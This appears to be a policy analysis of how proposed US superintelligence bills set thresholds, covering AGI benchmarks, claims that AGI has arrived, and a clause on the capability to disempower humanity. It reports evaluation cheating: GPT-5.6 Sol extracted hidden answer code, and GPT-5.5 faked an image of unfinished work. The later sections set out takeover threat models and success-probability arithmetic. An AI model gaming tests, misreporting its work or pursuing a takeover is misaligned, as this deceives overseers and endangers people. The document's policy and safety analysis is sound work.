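Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1. On that measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (The starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

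The direction of this result is convincing, but the exact figures are fragile. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. If the replacement were 1%, still a terrible score, the geometric mean would be about 39%. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. But these percentages measure different things, so a rough match is weak evidence for either.

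Whether weak domains should count so heavily depends on the purpose. Fourati wants to know whether a system is generally intelligent, and it is reasonable to require even abilities for that. A lawmaker who fears a catastrophe has less reason to require them, because a system that can't remember anything from one day to the next could still do enormous damage in an afternoon. A ban based on Fourati's measure would tend to cover too few systems, because the most uneven ones would get the lowest scores even if their strengths were dangerous.

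### A 2026 successor

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) shares three authors with the DeepMind levels paper. It argues that existing efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The second criticism is fair, because Hendrycks and colleagues report no scores for well-educated adults. They also describe 100% as the mark of a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered every area tested, a standard many graduates wouldn't meet.

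Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to machines and to a large sample of people under the same conditions, then reporting what percentage of people each system outperforms. The tasks should be secret so nobody can train a model on them, and an independent party should check the results. The human sample should represent adults who have finished secondary school.

Their list also has ten entries: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. It leaves out speed, which makes up a tenth of the total for Hendrycks and colleagues, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. It gives social cognition its own entry, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several domains. So although both groups of experts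 started from research on human cognition, their lists would lead to different assessments of a system that was fast but had very poor social skills.

The proposal is more rigorous than its predecessors, but the paper profiles only three hypothetical systems and gives no scores for real ones. It also reports that good tests are largely missing for four of the ten domains (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition). Results in those four could easily decide whether a system exceeds people in most domains.

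It also shows how hard it would be to use the best human as the comparator. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample. Beating the sample's top score would be a stronger test, but Burnell and colleagues warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best of a thousand volunteers may score far below the best person alive, and a second thousand would probably produce a different maximum. The median would vary much less between samples, which is a practical reason for a statute to name it even if the sponsors care more about exceeding the best.

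### The jagged profile

GPT-5's scores, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, are an example of a jagged profile, in which a system is far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. With such a profile, the share of domains that a definition requires a system to pass can determine for years whether the system counts as superintelligent. The share would hardly matter if abilities rose together, as they tend to in people, because a system that passed most domains would soon pass all of them.

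Two more hypothetical systems can be compared with the median professional in the same ten domains. The first is slightly better than the professional in six domains and useless in the other four. The second far surpasses the best human alive in five domains and is slightly worse than the professional in the other five. A ban on systems that exceed humans in "most domains" covers the first but not the second, although nearly everyone would find the second more worrying.

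Raising the share to "virtually all" makes such misses more common. GPT-5 scored zero on rhythm and musical judgement, and if those abilities counted as separate domains, a system could remain legal partly because it could not keep a rhythm. Lowering the share to "a broad range" would cover the second system, but also many ordinary commercial products.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for taking the gaps seriously. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts, and they expect poor memory to limit everything else a system does over days or weeks. This is plausible for long projects but applies less to domains like music. Counting domains also doesn't show whether a gap severely limits a system or hardly matters.

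Engineers can also work around the gaps. A developer can give a model a very long text, such as an entire codebase, in place of a lasting memory, or connect it to a search engine to make up for its unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition should concern what a system accomplishes, not how. For a ban, the second view seems better. A system that can run a long criminal fraud does the same harm whether it remembers its victims' names or looks them up in a file. But the first view is still useful for testing. Workarounds tend to fail on longer tasks, so a short test can overstate what a system will manage over a month.

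### What "easily modified" does to the test

The clause on easy modification, which appears in the first summary from Sanders and Casar and in S. 2938, makes a tester's job much larger. The tester has to measure the system as it is and also everything it could easily become.

Adding tools is one way to change a system without changing its model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and people will use the system with its tools anyway. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, the software built around it, which is awkward because a person doesn't become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system searches the internet during a history exam, the exam measures its ability to search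 rather than its memory.

Burnell and colleagues would therefore give the human participants the same tools. That is fair, but it means comparing the system with people using tools instead of unaided people. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should be allowed AI tools as well, and the answer could determine whether a ban on systems that exceed humans covers any system at all. If people may consult the system being tested, they can copy its answers and never do worse than it, so no system could exceed them.

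Extra computation at run time can also raise a model's score substantially. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on one attempt in ten, while the median professional solves half of such problems. If the model makes 22 independent attempts and a reliable check picks out a correct answer, it succeeds about 90% of the time, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. The model is unchanged but costs 22 times as much to run. Real attempts aren't independent, and many problems have no reliable check, so the gain would usually be smaller. But a score means little unless the tester states how much computation the system was allowed.

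Fine-tuning, or further training on a limited set of examples, changes the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a small trainable add-on might one day give a model the lasting memory it lacks. Fourati calculated that a modest improvement, raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30%, would add only three points to the ordinary average but increase the stricter score substantially. If someone published a cheap method for doing this, older models whose files were available might suddenly count as "easily modified", and a model that a company had lawfully released could then be over the threshold.

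The clause replaces s in the rule with the highest score that anyone could reach by an easy modification. Testers can't observe that score directly. They can try a few dozen modifications and report the best result, but they may miss a better one. A prosecutor can prove that a system is covered by producing a single easy modification that works, while a developer would have to rule out every easy modification to show that it isn't covered.

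It is also unclear whether one modified version has to pass in all the required domains at once. A base model might beat professionals at nothing, while ten fine-tuned copies each beat them in a different domain. No single copy would come close to "most domains". But a competent engineer might need only a morning to write a simple program that sends each question to the right copy, and the combined system would pass in all ten.

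*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that, even for the original system, the definition Hendrycks and colleagues use doesn't state whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. If prompted performance isn't enough, a developer could argue that a model which drafts excellent contracts on request lacks the ability because it never drafts one unasked. If prompted performance is enough, the result depends on the prompt. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in principle but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that produced its best results. Writing a better prompt is about the easiest modification there is, so a skilled user's results should count under this clause.

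Drafters could make the clause more testable by defining "easily". They might count only modifications that cost less than 1% of the original training budget, take under 30 days and use methods that were public when the developer released the system. A developer would then know which experiments to run before release, and a later discovery wouldn't make an old model illegal. But a model would stay legal even if a technique discovered after its release let anyone turn it into a superintelligence, and its files might already be on thousands of computers.

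## Whether current systems already meet the breadth threshold

Most of the prominent people who say that AI passed a historic threshold in 2026 mean that AGI has arrived, but Elon Musk says that superintelligence has. The weaker claim about AGI matters too, because the breadth condition in S. 5493 is much easier to meet than Bostrom's definition.

### Who claims what

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he was more tentative about Astra itself, saying of AGI's arrival that "it might be about this model". According to Fortune (2026), he thinks the "AGI era" could be said to start with AI that operates a computer as a person does. Siegler, a technology writer, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy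 thing".

Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more guarded. He called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close, according to the Australian publication Information Age.

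Musk's claim is much stronger. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk posted that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. He didn't say which model he meant.

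The singularity is a different idea, a point after which people can no longer predict or control how technology develops. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* attributes the claim in its title to both men but quotes nothing from Altman to support this. The claim is about the pace of change, and there is some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. But an AI that was good only at AI research could speed up progress without coming near the breadth threshold, so a faster pace doesn't show that any system has met it.

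Other people in the industry expect superintelligence soon but don't say it is here. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think it may arrive as early as 2027. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also describes it as approaching.

### The argument for AGI, premise by premise

Brockman and Huang asserted that AGI had arrived without giving much of an argument. Four academics had published one in *Nature* early in 2026: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. Erika Johnson summarised it for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes parts of it. It goes roughly like this:

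1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, in many domains and with real skill.
2. The fair comparison is with an individual human, and no individual is perfect or good at everything.
3. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, so they should judge machines the same way.
4. The best language models hold convincing conversations, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.
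5. Therefore the best language models have general intelligence.

Chen and his co-authors describe three tiers of evidence and think current models have reached the first two, ordinary conversation and expert problem-solving. They don't require the third, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, because hardly any humans achieve them. They don't claim that superintelligence has arrived.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous post, rejected the third premise. He argued that an enormous look-up table could, in principle, hold a good answer to every question anyone might type, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so how a system produces its answers is relevant to whether it is intelligent. Maudlin may well be right about intelligence, but his objection wouldn't help a company much in court, because S. 5493 refers to "cognitive performance", and a look-up table that wrote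 better contracts than a lawyer would outperform the lawyer.

Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noticed that the first premise defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but that the four academics later dismiss a requirement to perform tasks needing a body as "anthropocentric". Under a statute, someone would likewise have to decide whether driving a car is a cognitive task. A third commenter, Will Conner, thought general intelligence might require a system to form its own goals. Chen and his co-authors reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. The breadth condition in S. 5493 doesn't require autonomy either, although S. 2938 does.

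The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion seems weaker than any of these. The fourth premise lists impressive successes, but whether a system can do "almost all cognitive tasks" depends on how few it fails at. The second premise gives a reason to overlook some failures, because no one person can both do neurosurgery and write operas. It gives less reason to overlook failures at things nearly every adult can do, such as remembering a conversation from last week. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related objection, that the four academics move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

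If the argument is sound, models match individual people. That would meet the breadth threshold in the first summary of the Sanders-Casar bill, but not the one in the introduced version.

### What the critics are measuring against

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of AI companies, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage devised a test of ten tasks that an AGI should do at least as well as the best human experts, including writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-quality discoveries.

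Marcus is right that Huang should have defined his term. But Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of Marcus's ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. This also seems right, since hardly anyone can write an Oscar-quality screenplay. Marcus also helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares systems with a well-educated adult. Astra could meet that definition and still fail his ten tasks.

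Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, but a system can be worse than a child at several things and still outperform adults in most domains. Such failures would show only that Astra doesn't match people at everything, and no bill sets its threshold that high.

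The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar objection to Musk's claim. He asked why, if superintelligence exists, no car can drive itself in all conditions, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) records the obvious replies that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun's objection is more relevant than Walsh's because Musk was claiming superintelligence, which requires ability far beyond that of humans in nearly every domain.

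### Results on tests

The table below gives recent results from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an evaluation by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs that test. OpenAI has an interest in good scores, and it reports the model's highest score across all levels of reasoning effort.

| Test | What the system does | Result | Human score for comparison |
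| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solves very hard mathematics problems | Astra 97.6% | none given |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | works out unfamiliar games without instructions | Astra 62.7% | people can solve every game |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | the same games | Astra 99.9% | people can solve every game |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | answers PhD-level questions in many subjects | Astra 57.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 65.0% | none given |
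| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | operates a computer, with credit for partly finished tasks | Astra 72.6% | none given |
| AutomationBench | does professional work | Astra 41.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 31.4% | none given |

Only ARC-AGI-3 includes a proper human comparison. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and recorded how many moves each needed. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it. Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, so on this test it outperforms a standard close to the median adult.

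The two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because of the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so it can keep using them. Astra's better-than-human result on moves comes from the Provider Adapter. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

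The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, but the 99.9% score seems more relevant to a ban, because the Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own model and leaves the model itself unchanged. If a statute covered systems that somebody could "easily" modify, using the adapter would be among the easiest modifications.

ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, so a perfect score removes one reason to deny that Astra is AGI but doesn't establish that it is. The score could still count towards a breadth threshold as evidence of capability in one of several domains.

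Humanity's Last Exam shows how much it matters whether a system is compared with one person or a group of specialists. Almost nobody could answer 57% of its roughly 2,500 questions, because almost nobody has doctoral knowledge of more than one or two subjects. A panel with one specialist for each subject might do much better than Astra.

The top scores also belong to different systems. On an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, Astra leads in mathematics with 170 points. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The bills apply to one system at a time, so a prosecutor couldn't combine the best results of every company, as people can when they say that "AI" has arrived.

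### Time horizons

A time horizon measures the length of task a system can handle. A system with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because systems succeed more often at easier tasks, and it is closer to what an employer means by saying that a worker can do the job.

METR produces the best-known time horizons, mostly from software tasks, and lately it has struggled to measure them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks and concentrated on AI research, which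 is only one domain. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

OpenAI has published success rates for its agents on internal research tasks. According to a Russian report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

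These two figures allow a rough estimate of the 50% and 80% horizons. When the task length doubles, the odds of success fall from 46:54 to 35:65, or to about 0.63 times their previous value. If each doubling has the same effect and a typical task sits near the middle of its range, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours and the 80% horizon is about 15 minutes. The 80% estimate lies far outside the data, so only its rough size is meaningful. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

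Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the famous charts mislead people. It finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam thinks METR's tasks suit machines because a program has to be able to grade them. Success rates also vary widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involve writing code to run and serve models.

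### Benchmarks are not jobs

A system with a human's score on a test can't necessarily do what a human with that score could do, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* If a law graduate passes the bar exam, an employer can reasonably assume that they can also read a letter, ask a client what happened and notice that a page is missing. The exam doesn't have to test those things because nearly everyone who passes can do them. Epoch AI's *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives further reasons for the gap between a system's scores and its abilities: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models to do well on the benchmarks.

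The best measure of how well AI does paid work is probably the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real projects by freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to a Chinese report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human graders compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

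When the index began in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the record was about 16%. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that on 10 November 2026 the record was 41.3%, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra, the model that prompted the announcements of AGI, completed 20.8%. Systems do best at audio, images, reports and finding data. They often fail at programming and at projects with many files that have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house.

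This comparison slightly understates what the AI systems can do, because the freelancers' own work sets the standard and so gets full marks by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably disappoint some clients too. But the comparison also favors the systems in one way, since the index leaves out conversations with clients and projects that last for months.

The July round also showed that a regulator would struggle to automate such a test. GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model it had failed to make, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the model file. AI graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

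Two other tests of professional work give very different results. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November, sets long tasks in 11 fields, each task with an eight-hour limit. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report, gives a best score of 12%, by Claude Opus 5.5, and a score of zero for every model in law. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered some of the scores, and the tasks were written by start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so had some reason to make them hard. On Epoch AI's own office tasks, Hong and colleagues found that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65%. But that is a share of the points on a marking scheme, and a report that earned 65% might still be unusable.

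### The three wordings applied

The evidence supports different answers depending on how the threshold is worded and what current systems are compared with. These answers are judgements, because nobody has tested a current system against an agreed list of domains.

| Wording | Median adult | Median professional in each field | Best human in each field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Match or exceed" across a broad range | almost certainly met | arguable | not met |
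| "Exceed" across most | depends on the list of domains | not shown, but getting closer | not met |
| "Greatly exceed" in virtually all | not met | not met | not met |

Whether Astra meets a test of **"match or exceed across a broad range"** depends on whom it is compared with. Against the median adult, it very likely does. Most adults can't solve research-level mathematics problems, turn a known software flaw into a working attack or answer PhD-level chemistry questions, and these tasks are quite different from one another. Against professionals, the answer depends on whether a court looks at tests or at finished work. Astra's exam results would support a finding that it matches professionals in several fields, but its score of 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index would support the opposite finding. Against the best humans, the evidence covers only a few fields, mainly mathematics and perhaps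 computer security.

So the first Sanders-Casar summary would probably have banned Astra if "human" meant a typical adult.

Reporters attribute the wording "exceed across most" to S. 5493. If the comparison is with the median adult, whether current systems meet this test depends on what counts as a domain. If the domains are occupations, even a system that fails most Upwork projects would beat a typical adult, who has never opened the software. If they are mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social understanding, the median adult is competent at all of them, and good tests barely exist for some. A regulator using occupations would probably find that the best current models are illegal, while one using mental faculties couldn't yet tell.

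The Remote Labor Index suggests that current systems don't exceed the median professional at most tasks. Its 41.3% figure is the share of projects on which the system did at least as well as the freelancer, so the share on which it did better can't be higher and is probably lower. But the highest score rose by about 25 percentage points in four months, so a court ruling in late 2026 that no system exceeded professionals at most tasks could be out of date by the following summer.

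Sanders seems to have the best humans in mind, since Axios quotes him describing superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human". By that standard, no current system comes close to exceeding people in most domains. But the bill's reported text doesn't contain those words, and a judge could decide that "human cognitive performance" means the performance of ordinary humans.

No current system meets the wording "greatly exceed in virtually all", which resembles Bostrom's, whichever humans it is compared with. A median adult can work out the games in ARC-AGI-3 reasonably well, so a system can't do vastly better than people on them, and nobody has shown that systems have a large lead in memory or social understanding. Their failures on paid work are enough to show that they don't greatly exceed professionals in virtually all areas.

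Musk's claim therefore fails on the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, although the achievement that prompted it was extraordinary. Alpöge's proof originally ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof within a day, although conventional peer review is still far behind. Even if reviewers find no errors, the proof comes from only one domain. A mathematician also worked with Claude for about six weeks to produce it, so it is better evidence of what the two can do together than of what Claude can do alone.

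Wang makes a more careful version of the optimistic case. He thinks models now have the intelligence to surpass people in every field and lack only specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. That may prove a good forecast, but the definitions in the bills, like Bostrom's, concern performance, and a system that lacks the know-how to finish the job doesn't yet meet them.

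## Ability to disempower humanity as the threshold

Under S. 5493, a system that could plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity would be illegal even if it failed every project in the Remote Labor Index. Unlike the first condition, this second one doesn't require anyone to list domains or choose a comparator. But "disempowerment" can mean several different disasters, and whether a system could cause one depends partly on the world around it.

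### Four ways to lose control

Disempowerment means that people can no longer decide their own future and can't recover the ability to do so. A government that hands its tax system to an AI has only delegated a task, as long as it can take the task back. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) includes a similar condition in its test for AI in government. People must be able to correct the system or shut it down without needing abilities greater than their own. The right to overrule an AI is of little use to people if only an equally capable AI could judge when to use it.

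Humanity could lose control without going extinct. A law that mentioned only extinction would permit a system that kept everyone alive and well fed but powerless. S. 5493 avoids this gap by naming both destruction and disempowerment.

In a coup by humans using AI, the AI follows orders and the people giving them gain the power. Some humans still control the future, so a lawyer could argue that "humanity" hasn't lost control, although nearly all of its members have. Casar seems to want the law to cover this case. In the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' release, he warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". S. 2938 lists the two dangers separately. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill's "adverse AI incidents" include loss of control and weaponisation by foreign adversaries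 or terrorists. A coup by a domestic general would probably have to come under a third entry, major harm to civil liberties, which understates how serious a coup is.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower route. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably content. As AI takes over the work, that reason weakens, and people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. Rost sees a related pressure inside government, where there will always be a case for giving another task to a system that does every task better than any human institution.

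The disempowerment condition in S. 5493 doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, because no single system plans or executes it. The breadth condition would do more to prevent it, since AI can't replace most workers until it can do most kinds of work.

### What a takeover would require

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the fear of a takeover into separate claims. The systems that worry him have three properties:

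- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make plans and carry them out, using a model of how the world works.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model is accurate enough to represent what they could gain by holding power over people.

He then argues that if such systems are possible, people will have strong incentives to build them. Making them safe will be much harder than making them attractive to use, so some will seek power in ways nobody intended. Together they could permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, which would be a catastrophe.

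The first property requires superiority only in some tasks, so a system could have it and still be very bad at music and law.

S. 5493 uses only the part of this argument about ability. Carlsmith needs the claims about motives to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The bill's clause, as reported, doesn't mention motives, so like the breadth condition, it would ban a system whether or not it obeys people.

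There is also a philosophical reason to ignore a system's motives, besides the difficulty of telling whether it is obedient. Rost cites the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines a person's freedom as no one having an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that capacity is never used. On this view, even a perfectly kind superintelligent ruler would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to challenge it.

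Pettit, however, objects only to uncontrolled power. Many armies could overthrow their governments, but citizens accept them because courts, budgets and habits of obedience restrain them. The clause has no exemption for a system under proper control, so it is stricter than Pettit's principle. The strongest argument for the stricter rule is that nobody knows how to guarantee control over a system much cleverer than its controllers. Rost argues that the usual checks would weaken together, because they all depend on people being able to understand what the system is doing.

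### The clause, word by word

The Los Angeles Times gives the condition as having "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity".

"Sufficient" implies a probability of success but doesn't state one. In ordinary speech, a darts player who hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws lacks the ability to hit it, so the ordinary meaning favours a high probability. But the purpose of the law favours a very low one, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths. Drafters could specify a figure, such as 1%, though no test could measure the risk that precisely.

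"Capabilities" can mean skills or present powers. A surgeon without a hospital has the skill to operate but not the means. If the word means present powers, a developer can comply by keeping a system offline. That reading doesn't fit the bill's ban on developing superintelligence as well as deploying it. A system in training may have no customers, money or internet access, so a test of present powers would hardly ever apply during development. "Capabilities" must therefore include what a system could do in other settings.

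"Plan" must mean a plan with a real chance of working, since any chatbot can produce a scheme for conquering the world. A court would have to judge that chance from expert opinion.

"Plan and execute" probably excludes a system that can only plan, but it is harder to decide whether a system has executed a plan when people carry it out. If a colonel asks a text-only system how to seize power and follows its advice with his regiment, the colonel executed the plan and the system was his adviser. If another system uses email to hire a courier, a laboratory technician and a programmer, none of whom knows what the work is for, the system has executed its plan through them. A reasonable test is whether the people involved understood the aim and were free to refuse. This test is least helpful when a system persuades the colonel to want a coup, because he understands the aim and could refuse, but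 the system still achieves what it planned.

An engineer can also connect a text-only system to email and a bank account in an afternoon, which would give it the means to act. Sanders and Casar's published summary applies the words "can easily be modified" only to the breadth condition. If the enacted text had the same structure, a defence lawyer could argue that Congress knew how to count easy modifications and chose not to count them for disempowerment. If that argument succeeded, the system would be legal until somebody connected it. Drafters could avoid this result by putting the phrase in both conditions.

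The phrase "including by overthrowing", which appears in the summary and the later release, can be read in two ways. It may only introduce an example, in which case overthrowing the US government counts only as part of disempowering humanity, and the phrase adds almost nothing. Or it may extend the definition, so that the ability to overthrow the US government is enough. Judges are reluctant to treat words in a statute as redundant, which favours the second reading. Even under that reading, a system able to overthrow only another country's government, such as Luxembourg's, would still be legal.

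The summary also used the word "undermining", which could cover a persuasion tool. Suppose a tool talks to half the voters in a close election and persuades 2% of them to switch to the other candidate. That is 1% of all voters, which changes the margin by two percentage points and could decide the result. If the tool used honest arguments, the change of government would be lawful and few people would call it undermining, but the word would fit well if the tool spread forged evidence of a rigged count.

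But the clause concerns what a system can do, and a tool that can persuade voters of the truth about a candidate can usually also persuade them of a lie about the vote count. Under the summary, a strong persuasion tool might therefore qualify as superintelligence if it could plan and run a campaign by itself. A tool that only drafted advertisements for human staff would not qualify, because it didn't execute anything. If the word "undermining" were removed, a persuasion tool would have to be able to bring down the government or persuade humanity to give up its power, which is much closer to what the sponsors say they fear.

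### The same model in different settings

Whether a model could disempower humanity depends on the model itself, what it has access to, how many copies are running and how good everyone else's defences are. A model could therefore cross the threshold without changing, for example because those defences weakened.

Suppose that a takeover needs 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the plan about 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Without any change to the model, that chance falls to about 1% if better security reduces its success at each step to 80%, and rises to about 36% if a careless employee gives it an administrator's password that increases its success at each step to 95%.

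More copies of a model can make more attempts. With the better security, 60 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success if defenders never noticed the failures. But the first failure would probably alarm defenders, and copies of one model would tend to fail at the same step, so copies may help more by dividing up the work than by repeating it.

A developer controls a model's access and the number of copies only while it keeps the model's files private. It never controls the defences, which belong to others, such as hospitals that update their software and laboratories that check orders for dangerous DNA. Read literally, the clause could make a company's model illegal because someone else's security had got worse.

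A model can also fall below the threshold as defences improve. One that could overwhelm the defences of 2026 might be harmless in 2036 if banks, armies and power companies all had better AI protecting them. It would be sensible to let the law's coverage change with the danger, but a developer planning a three-year project can't know how good those defences will be when it finishes, so it can't know whether the law will cover its model.

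Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying standard test conditions, as governments do when they measure how much fuel a car uses. For example, the test could be what a system could do with open internet access, $10 million and 10,000 copies, against the defences that existed when training began. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would be the same for every developer. The law would also need to cover systems that are dangerous in the conditions where they are actually used, because some owners will give a system far more than $10 million. The breadth threshold also depends on access, since tools improve scores, but it doesn't depend on anyone's defences.

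### Four hard cases

The table classifies four hypothetical systems under the wording that reporters attribute to S. 5493. It compares each system, with the access it has now, to an ordinary person.

| | Can plan and execute destruction or disempowerment | Can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Exceeds people in most domains** | a million cooperating copies of a human-level model, if they count as one system | a broadly superhuman system with no means of acting |
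| **Doesn't exceed people in most domains** | a mediocre system with authority over nuclear weapons | a narrow pathogen-design tool |

The pathogen-design tool only suggests genetic changes that would make a virus deadlier. It meets neither threshold, because it has one narrow skill and doesn't plan or execute an attack. Leaving it out of the definition of superintelligence seems right, because the danger depends on a person using it, and a weapons law suits that better. The tool still clearly shouldn't be on open sale. Casar describes the capacity to develop biochemical weapons as a separate capability that his bill would halt.

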